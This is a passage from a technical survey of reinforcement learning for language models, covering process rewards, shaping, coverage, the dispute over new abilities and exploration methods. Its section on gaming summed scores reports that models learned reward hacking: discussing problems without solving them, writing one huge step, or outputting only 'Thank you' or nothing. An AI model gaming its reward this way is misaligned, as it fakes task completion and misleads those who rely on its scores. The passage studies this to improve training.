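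Labels from continuations estimate the chance of success after a step, which is the action value $Q$, not the step's own contribution. Jia and colleagues prove that using $Q$ as a step reward can produce the wrong policy, whereas using the advantage function of any policy avoids this problem. Suppose a policy chooses between two three-step routes with equal probability. The first route succeeds 60% of the time. The second succeeds only if the last action is right, which happens 30% of the time under the current policy.

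| Route, with the right last action | $Q$ at each step | Sum | Advantage at each step | Sum | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.15, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 60% |
| Other | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.15, 0, 0.70 | 0.55 | 100% |

Summing $Q$ rewards the agent repeatedly for being in a promising position. Summing the advantages counts each change in position once, so the total is the true chance of success minus the starting value of 0.45.

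### How models game summed scores

A process reward model also makes mistakes, and the language model learns to exploit them during training. *VeriGate* (2026) lists bias, poor calibration and reward hacking as its weaknesses compared with a reliable check of the final answer. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed by update 25. By update 80, the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

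Cheng and colleagues found that the scorer gave high marks to steps that discussed how to approach a problem, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. With a baseline that penalised responses for having more steps, the model put everything into one very long step. In other runs it wrote only "Thank you" or nothing at all, which scored well because the scorer reads from left to right, so its score can't reflect the fact that no solution follows.

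Their remedy, PURE, replaces the sum of future scores with the minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. Summing the scores from each step onward gives returns of 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.7, so if no baseline is subtracted, every step becomes more probable, including the wrong third step. Using the minimum instead gives a return of −0.5 to each of the first three steps and 0 to the step after the wrong one. Adding more high-scoring steps can then no longer raise the response's return.

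| Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Before training | Answer key only | Step scores only (PURE) | Step scores, plus answer keys for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

PURE needed about 30% as many updates as training on the answer key to reach the same accuracy, but that figure leaves out the work of labeling and the compute for the scorer. On the larger mathematics model, nearly all of the mixed method's 5-point lead comes from one small competition set, AMC23, and without that set the lead is 0.6 points. On the general 7-billion-parameter model, the gain is spread over four of the five benchmarks.

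Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed gaming but did not prevent it. When training used step scores alone, the true success rate eventually dropped while the scores kept rising, in one run at update 270. Checking answers against answer keys prevented this in the main runs. But in a run with doubled step scores, the check accepted some long, repetitive responses, and training collapsed within five updates.

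Step rewards are safer when they come from an exact check. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compares each reasoning trace with a known correct one in artificial logic tasks. Training on the final answer alone made models worse than the pretrained baseline at abductive reasoning (inferring causes from observations). Giving the trace 20% of the reward weight restored this ability.

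### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a condition under which extra rewards cannot mislead an agent in this way. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the agent for the change:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

This is potential-based shaping. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero at the end, all intermediate terms cancel, so the extra rewards in a rollout add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy receives the same total extra reward from the same start state, so the best policy does not change. An agent that goes back and forth between two states gains and loses equal amounts of extra reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward changes the best policy in some environment.

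If the potential in the shop example is the predicted chance of success, the per-step rewards are the temporal differences from the last section. The advantage rewards that Jia and colleagues recommend have the same form, but they use the policy's value function as the potential and are averaged over possible next states.

Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged and can help only by reducing its noise, because the shaped return from step $t$ onward is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, the ordinary return minus a baseline. If GRPO adds the shaping rewards into one total per rollout, they have no effect, since every attempt at the same prompt gets the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ and subtracting the group mean removes it.

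Neither summed scores nor PURE's minimum meets the condition, so both can favour responses that don't solve the problem. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) keeps the outcome reward and adds bonuses for states that earlier led to success and penalties for those that led to failure. These additions are meant to preserve the outcome reward's best policies.

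Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, learn step rewards for agents by applying a DPO loss to pairs of better and worse rollouts. An action's reward is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the process reward model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the previous policy. In SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations without answer keys, the method raised goal completion by up to 48% when the agent talked to GPT-4o.

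Liu and colleagues describe these rewards as potential-based shaping, but their proof leaves an extra term, $\beta[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)]$, which differs between rollouts unless the previous policy equals the reference policy. The algorithm also normalises each step's reward separately and adds it to the outcome advantage without summing the later rewards. The update therefore lacks the cancellation that keeps potential-based shaping from changing which policy is best.

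## What the starting model can already do: coverage and the dispute over new abilities

The hardest examples in the last section need exponentially many rollouts because the learner starts with no information about which answer is right and almost never succeeds. A language model starts from pretraining, so how much it can learn from one reward at the end of a rollout depends on how often it already succeeds.

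### Response coverage and best-of-N sampling

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this by response coverage. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a policy's response to prompt $x$ is optimal, which for a pass-or-fail reward means correct. On average, it takes $1/p(x)$ samples to see such a response. Response coverage is the mean of this number over prompts:

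$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(x)}\right]$$

A smaller $C$ is better. For the single prompt 17 × 24, which the model answers correctly 60% of the time, $C$ is 1.67. Over many prompts, the hard ones contribute most of the mean. If one prompt in a hundred has a success rate of 1 in 10,000, $C$ is at least 100, however easy the others are.

Response coverage determines how well a model can do without any training. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the software draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This fails only if all $N$ are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^N$. Since $1-p \le e^{-p}$, and $e^{-u} \le 1/u$ for any positive $u$,

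$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN} \le \frac{1}{pN}$$

Averaging over prompts gives a failure rate of at most $C/N$.

With $C = 6$ and $N = 60$, the bound is 10%. For a single prompt, $C = 6$ means $p = 1/6$, and the exact failure rate is $(5/6)^{60}$, or about 0.002%. The bound is much higher because it has to hold for every mix of prompts with the same $C$. If the model always solves 90% of the prompts and solves each of the others once in 51 attempts on average, $C$ is again 6, but best-of-60 fails on 3% of prompts.

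Best-of-$N$ always samples from the base model, while reinforcement learning samples from the policy it is updating. Training therefore depends on that policy's current coverage, which can get worse even as the average reward rises.

### Pretraining as exploration

The pretrained model writes "408" in 60% of its attempts, whereas a program that drew three tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would write it about once in two quadrillion attempts. Before the model receives any reward, pretraining has thus replaced most of the exploration that a classical agent does by trial and error.

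Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that starting from a pretrained model both helps and limits reinforcement learning. A language model easily finds rewards near its usual responses, but most text far from them is nonsense and earns nothing, so training may never move far from those responses. By contrast, programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go from scratch, could keep improving with no explicit upper limit.

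### The argument that training only sharpens

Many researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning sharpens a model without teaching it anything new. They argue that gradients come only from responses the model samples, so training never reinforces a response that the model never samples. Training can therefore only make the model's existing behaviour more frequent.

Gradients come from sampled responses, which severely limits learning on hard problems. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 32 attempts at each problem in a common mathematics training set, and on more than half of the problems every attempt failed. With GRPO, a group of responses that all fail contributes nothing to the gradient. However, each update also affects responses that the model did not sample. Lowering the probability of one token raises that of others, and all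 prompts share the same weights, so training on one problem can change the answers to another.

"Never sampled" is also too strong. A softmax gives every possible text a positive probability, so the phrase can only mean that a response is too rare to appear during the run. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Invisible Leash?* that even after 8,192 failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as 0.037% at 95% confidence. Once the first successes appear, rare responses can become common through many small steps, because each batch comes from the updated model. If each update raises the odds of success by 1%, about 700 updates multiply them by 1,000, which takes the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11.

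Whether the result counts as new depends on how one defines an ability. Suppose a problem has five independent steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. Training on single steps might raise each success rate to 70%, which would raise the probability of solving the problem to $0.7^5$, or 17%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use this example to argue that sharpening individual steps creates new abilities to solve whole problems. This example is a borderline case of a new ability, because the original model would still have a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. With ten steps, few people would call it the same ability, since the success rate would rise from about 1 in 170,000 to 2.8%.

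### What base models solve in hundreds of attempts

Yue and colleagues tested the sharpening claim with pass@k. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its base model cannot solve even in hundreds of attempts. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Trained models did better with few attempts, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table tracks one GRPO run from Qwen2.5-7B on problems from a competition mathematics set.

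| Updates | Training problems: pass@1 / pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved and found sound reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses do not explain its results. The choice of algorithm made little difference, since six algorithms ended with a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the test problems. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every $k$.

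A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51%, because the trained model almost never solves the second problem.

Sharpening does not have to cause this loss. In the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective, every correct response to a prompt becomes more probable by the same factor. Wu and colleagues prove that this cannot lower pass@k for any $k$. The losses must therefore come from differences between real training and the ideal, such as limited samples and weights shared between problems.

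The test also leaves little room for new abilities to appear when the base model already solves most problems in 256 attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues make this objection in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* and argue that Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds only for tasks where the base model has a decent pass@k.

### ProRL and longer training

ProRL, published in 2025, argued that longer training can enable a model to solve problems that its base model cannot, even with extensive sampling. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a KL penalty, looser clipping on probability increases, a filter to remove uninformative groups, and periodic resets of the reference policy. Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, later compared the trained model with its base model at up to 16,384 attempts per question.

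| Task | One attempt: base / ProRL | Most attempts tested | Success at that number: base / ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs with 20 vertices | 0.0% / 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% / 100% |
| Boxnet, a puzzle task | 2.4% / 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% / 49.2% |
| Family relationships | 14% / 84% | 1,024 | 100% / 88% |
| Counting legs | 4% / 28% | 1,024 | 40% / 30% |

Results on graph colouring support both sides of the dispute. If each model gets only one attempt, the trained model appears to have an ability that the base model lacks, but the base model solved 90% of the same problems when it had 4,096 attempts. Boxnet is better evidence of new abilities, because the ProRL model kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested.

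Across all 3,404 questions, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, and failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts may go unsolved when the sampling is repeated. Such a loss also matters little to a user who asks once. But the losses exceeded the gains for all eight trained models in the comparison, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

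Smaller studies from 2026 also find that, on ordinary benchmarks, training lets models solve few problems that their base models could not. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved only after training when it always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, its base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. This standard is generous, since eight failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, but such gains were still rare. Much of the remaining improvement came from finishing within the token limit and answering more reliably.

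Evidence from agents suggests that training can add new abilities, but the tests were less demanding. After three rounds of training, the search agent in *KARL* (2026) scored higher with the better of two attempts than its base model did with the best of sixteen. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so sixteen attempts are too few to show that KARL's base model could not.

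### New skills from old ones

Controlled experiments avoid uncertainty about what a model saw in pretraining. Yuan and colleagues invented functions that transform strings of text and taught a model each function separately. Reinforcement learning on tasks that combined two functions then taught the model to apply new combinations, including longer ones than it had trained on. Next-token training on the same data did not teach this ability. Neither did reinforcement learning on single functions, so the training tasks had to require combining functions.

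Wang and colleagues found that training on single steps could be enough to improve performance on multi-step problems. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The success rate on a complete problem correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Average performance improved, but the models got worse at some problems.

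In other experiments, practicing skills separately did not teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately still failed most problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but not if it had included only single problems. Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems to a training set didn't help a model solve the hard ones.

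Coverage can explain much of this disagreement. If a model can already carry a result from one step to the next, improving the individual steps is enough to produce complete solutions. But a model that almost never combines steps correctly earns almost no reward for doing so. Training on short combinations gives it problems it can solve often enough to learn from. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems to reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%.

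The clearest evidence for new procedures comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026). They pretrained a small model on an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model had to reduce a string to one symbol by applying rules such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". The reward depended only on the output's format and the final symbol. On hard problems, applying one rule at a time would have exceeded the limit of 256 tokens.

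On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, whereas the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The trained model had learned valid shortcuts that merge several rules, such as "bae becomes a". It began using these shortcuts more often after about 5,000 updates, and by about 12,500 it used them more than the single rules. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, because it also learned invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in those attempts. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same prompt, so it can suppress a shortcut that is more common among the failures.

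The token limit makes this result look more dramatic, since it ruled out the solution that the base model knew. But the shortcuts were absent from the pretraining data, and they were not just memorised strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, and in seven of nine test circuits the model correctly applied a simplification that training had never required. In the grammar, however, the shortcuts emerged only if the pretraining data contained rules applied in sequence. The same proportion of rule applications without the sequences was not enough.

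### Changing the starting probability

Most of these studies compare existing models. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, instead changed how often a model produced a target output before reinforcement learning began. One target was a line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. Another was the answer to a 2025 AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$.

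To raise the probability of the target, they fine-tuned a model on it. For the quotation, 20% of the examples were the target and the rest were other film quotations. To lower the probability, they trained the model to avoid the target. They then applied reinforcement learning with either a sparse reward, which required the target itself, or a dense reward, which gave partial credit. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the target.

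| Model and target | Probability raised: before / after sparse reward | Unmodified: before / after sparse / after dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 28.8 / 99.6 | 3.52 / 99.9 / over 98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 14.0 / 98.7 | 0.48 / 10.0 / 48.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 8.0 / 92.5 | 0.31 / 0.71 / 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 42.8 / 100 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME answer | 26.6 / 85.9 | 3.92 / 10.2 / 92.2 |

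Under the sparse reward, Qwen2-7B started at 3.5%, made no progress for about 40 updates and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and reached only 10%, which Clay and colleagues count as a failure. The chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts is 25% at the higher starting rate and 4% at the lower one. Every model whose probability of producing the quotation had been lowered to zero stayed at zero. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, never learned the quotation unless fine-tuning had first made it likely, so size did not make up for poor coverage.

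However, no single threshold holds for every task. The AIME run started at 3.9%, slightly higher than the successful quotation run, but still stalled at 10% under the sparse reward.

For the quotation, the dense reward was

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the target, and $n$ is the length of the longer text. This is the game of hot and cold from the last section.

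For the AIME problem, a 32-billion-parameter judge checked five steps of the solution. The equation factorises as $(4x-3y)(3x+2y) = 0$, and the two factors give 51 and 67 pairs respectively. Both counts include $(0,0)$, so the answer is 117. Later steps earned more, up to a total of 0.6. The right answer earned 1, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. Responses that repeated themselves without making progress lost points. With this reward, the unmodified model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, and some of its solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

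Clay and colleagues conclude that the limits other researchers attribute to reinforcement learning come from sparse rewards, and that dense rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. Their results support this for behaviour with starting rates of about 0.5% and 4%, but dense rewards never taught the behaviour to a model that started at 0.00%. In the lowered AIME model, the average reward climbed to about 0.6 while the success rate stayed at zero, which suggests that the model relearned most of the reasoning but still avoided the answer. The dense rewards also revealed a lot about the target, and each run used the same target for training and testing. The experiment therefore shows that partial credit can guide a model to a known solution, but not that the model can then solve other problems.

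### Why random rewards can help or harm

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when their rewards were random. If so, a higher test score alone does not show that a model learned from its reward.

Clay and colleagues attribute the effect to the range of training prompts. A model samples its most likely responses most often, so those responses receive random rewards most often. If the prompts are few and similar, training keeps reinforcing the same habits, which helps when those habits already lead to correct answers. Training on many different prompts reinforces arbitrary behaviour across all of them, and the model gradually loses what it has learned.

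They tested this by drawing rewards uniformly between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on two mathematics benchmarks after training on 100 mathematics prompts. After training on 10,000 general chat prompts, it barely improved on one and got worse on the other. Training OLMo 3, an open model without Qwen's strong bias towards mathematics, on 10,000 mixed prompts raised its entropy and caused its scores to collapse in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. With 100 mathematics prompts, its entropy fell slightly and it got worse mostly in mathematics, where accuracy on school problems dropped from 86% to about 32%.

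That drop is hard to reconcile with the explanation, because a model that is right 86% of the time should benefit from greater confidence in its usual answers. Frequent sampling also cannot be the full mechanism. The baseline proof shows that a reward that does not depend on the response has an expected gradient of zero, because rare responses each get a larger push, which exactly offsets the greater number of common ones. Any lasting change must come from chance in finite batches or from features such as clipping. The comparison also changed several things at once, since the narrow sets had fewer prompts, repeated them more often and covered a different subject. It still shows that the same uninformative reward can help one model and harm another, so a claim that a new reward improves reasoning needs a comparison run with random rewards, preferably on more than one family of models.

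## Exploring on purpose: bonuses, novelty and guided attempts

Reinforcement learning never taught the unmodified Qwen3-8B the film quotation in the last section, because the model never sampled it and nothing in the algorithm pushed the model to try different responses. In classical theory, exploration means giving up some immediate reward to learn more about an action. Suppose a slot-machine player has tried arm A 100 times and won 60% of the time, and has tried arm B four times and won twice. Arm A has the better record, but four tries give little information about B. With thousands of rounds left, the player should try B again, since finding a better arm early would improve the odds in every later round.

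Most language model training samples responses from the current policy, so the most probable responses get the most attempts, however often the model has already given them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, call this passive exploration. Active exploration deliberately seeks out informative responses.

### Entropy bonuses

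The simplest classical method adds the policy's entropy to the objective, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$J(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big]$$

An entropy bonus stops the policy from settling on one action too early, but it takes no account of what the model has already tried. Its effect also depends on the number of actions. Suppose the model makes a single choice in which one action earns 1 and all others earn 0. The policy that maximizes expected reward plus the bonus gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, where $r$ is the action's reward and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the six commands of GLAM's text game, this policy picks the right command 99.98% of the time. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it picks the right token only 15% of the time, because the tiny probabilities of the wrong tokens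 add up.

Qu and colleagues tested entropy bonuses on problems that their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually found correct answers to about 6% of them. An entropy bonus combined with a KL penalty did no better, and entropy rose out of control early in training and never recovered. Loosening the upper clipping limit, so that the tokens of a rare success could gain probability faster, also raised entropy without solving more problems. Their explanation is that a single update takes probability away from previously likely tokens but is too small to make the successful solution likely.

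Entropy may be more useful for assigning credit. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) restarted Qwen3-4B-Base from different points in its own solutions to 20 mathematics problems. New continuations of correct solutions succeeded less often from passages where the model had been uncertain (39%) than from confident passages (58%). For wrong solutions the pattern reversed, with 16% succeeding from uncertain passages and 7% from confident ones.

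Their method, EAPO, therefore rewards uncertain tokens more after a success and penalises confident tokens more after a failure. If $h_t$ is a token's entropy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the method multiplies the token's advantage by a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(\kappa\,\mathrm{sign}(A)\,h_t\right)$$

The weights average 1 within each response. With $\kappa = 1$ and equal numbers of tokens at $h = 1$ and $h = 0$, the tokens at $h = 1$ get weight 1.46 and those at $h = 0$ get 0.54 after a success, and the reverse after a failure. Because the weights depend on the outcome, the update no longer equals the policy gradient on average.

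On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 20.2% with EAPO and 12.5% with GRPO. Given 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems, it solved 16 at least once with EAPO and 10 with GRPO. The averages were much closer for Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason at length, at 73.5% with EAPO and 70.6% with GRPO.

### Optimism about untested answers

Optimism means acting as if each option were as good as the data allow, as in the algorithm for outcome rewards described earlier. A common version adds a bonus of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ to the average reward of an option tried $n$ times. Arm A then scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and arm B scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the player picks B. If B turns out to be poor, its average falls, its bonus shrinks with each try, and the player goes back to A.

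In online RLHF, the uncertainty concerns what people prefer. Two methods, SELM and VPO, start from a reward model that fits the recorded comparisons and also promises a high return:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \left[\ell(r) + \kappa \max_\pi J(\pi, r)\right]$$

Here $\ell(r)$ is the log-likelihood of the comparisons, $J$ the KL-penalised objective, and $\kappa$ the strength of the optimism. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that this formula produces no exploration. The inner maximum equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the normalising factor from the derivation of DPO. Adding 10 to the reward of every response raises this maximum by 10 but leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the fit to the comparisons and the best policy stay the same. With several other divergences in place of KL, the bonus favours responses that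 the reference policy already gives often.

Working versions of these methods avoid the problem. VPO measures rewards relative to a fixed comparison policy, so adding a constant no longer helps. The code for SELM and a related method, XPO, lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference policy. Li and colleagues generalise this into a family of bonuses called GEB. In their tests with a KL penalty, GEB raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 73.1% to between 74.3% and 75.0%, while SELM reached 74.2%. The gains were larger on mathematics, where the training problems were ones the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts. The share of 2025 AIME problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 23.2% to as much as 29.5%.

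Optimism can also fail because the algorithm compares the wrong pairs of answers. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. VPO draws both answers in a comparison from its current policy. If the first comparison leaves out the good answer, VPO may go on comparing the two bad ones, because each could still be much better than the good one, and comparing them with each other can't rule that out. If the largest possible reward $r_{\max}$ is $20\beta$, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying poor for over 240 million rounds.

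XPO and SELM correspond to drawing one of the two answers from the reference policy instead. This fails when the reference policy almost always gives a bad answer, because a good answer and a slightly better one both beat the bad answer every time, so the comparisons can't be used to tell which of them is better.

Li and Yan therefore compare an answer from the newest policy with one from the policy just before it. They measure the result by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds, and prove that it grows no faster than about

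$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 0.52. Earlier guarantees had a slightly better rate, $\sqrt{T}$, but included a factor exponential in $r_{\max}/\beta$. The new bound depends only polynomially on everything else, but that includes the number of possible answers, which is enormous for text. The proof also covers only a bandit without prompts.

### When the KL penalty replaces a bonus

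Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that online RLHF can do without optimism. Their algorithm fits a preference model to the data, adopts the policy that is best according to that model, and compares its answers with answers from the reference policy. In an ordinary bandit problem, such a greedy learner can abandon a good option forever after a few unlucky results. With a KL penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, however, every candidate for the best policy satisfies

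$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}$$

The learner therefore never completely stops sampling any answer. With the penalty, regret grows only logarithmically in $T$, whereas without it no algorithm can in general achieve regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

The bound also contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ but 485 million for $\beta = 0.05$. The guarantee is therefore informative only when the penalty is strong enough to keep the trained model close to where it started. Foster and colleagues cite a matching limit for passive exploration. Online DPO can need a number of reward queries at least on the order of

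$$\min\left(C_{\mathrm{cov}},\; e^{r_{\max}/\beta}\right)$$

where $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. XPO's bonus removes this dependence. If the policy is a softmax over $d$ fixed features, XPO needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy.

### Novelty in the model's own representations

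Many classical agents receive a bonus for visiting states they have seldom visited. Counting visits does not work for text, because long responses almost never repeat, so nearly every one would count as new. A better measure of novelty has to count differently worded solutions as the same when they use the same idea.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. They average the last layer's hidden states over a response and compress the result into a vector $h$ of 512 numbers. The bonus is

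$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

where the sum runs over the responses to compare with and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and nine earlier responses all had the vector (1, 0). Another response with that vector earns a bonus of 0.1, while one with the vector (0, 1) earns 1. If every kind of response had its own feature, the formula would reduce to $1/(\lambda + n)$, which is again a count.

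They first tested the measure without any training. They had the model write a large pool of responses, then used the measure to pick a diverse few to check for correctness. For Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, this made checking over 50% more efficient than picking at random on four of five sets of tasks. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, possibly because their hidden states distinguish solutions less well. The method also failed on responses sampled at high temperature, which flattens the token probabilities. This is presumably because incoherent text also counts as novel.

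Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to GRPO's reward during training. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved as many problems in 80 attempts as one trained with plain GRPO did in 256. The bonus also prevented the loss of pass@k at large $k$ that Yue and colleagues had found, though it slightly reduced accuracy with few attempts. But the software rebuilds $\Sigma$ for every batch, so the bonus compares a response only with others from the same batch, whereas a classical learner would keep track of what it had tried throughout the run.

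### A separate model for exploring

A novelty bonus can damage the model that receives it. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) argue that a mathematics reward covers only a small part of what a language model knows, so it cannot detect or repair damage elsewhere. Their method, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), gives the bonus to a separate copy of the model, the explorer, which nobody will use afterwards.

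The explorer trains with DAPO and a bonus for correct solutions that are novel. Rewarding novelty in wrong solutions made training unstable, because the explorer could get the bonus by writing novel nonsense. Novelty is measured with a small network that learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights, given the explorer's hidden states. The prediction is poor for unfamiliar solutions, so its error serves as the bonus. This technique, random network distillation, dates from 2018.

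The software then keeps the shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 in total, and discards any that loop or run too long. A fresh copy of the starting model, the student, imitates these solutions and then trains with DAPO on correctness alone. The full method repeats this cycle for several rounds. The explorers and students together get 300 updates, as many as the DAPO baseline. The table gives average pass@1 / pass@64 percentages on five mathematics benchmarks.

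| Model | Before training | DAPO | ExpDis, one round | ExpDis, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4 / 73.8 | 45.6 / 74.6 | 48.9 / 77.8 | 51.8 / 83.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1 / 79.9 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 66.5 / 87.6 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0 / 56.5 | 29.6 / 60.1 | 32.2 / 64.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

One round of ExpDis brought the smallest model to 52.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50.1% for DAPO. Removing either the filter or the student's own reinforcement learning lowered the score to 49.8%, so both were necessary for the gain over DAPO. The student's learning rate was a fifth of the baseline's, which may account for part of that gain.

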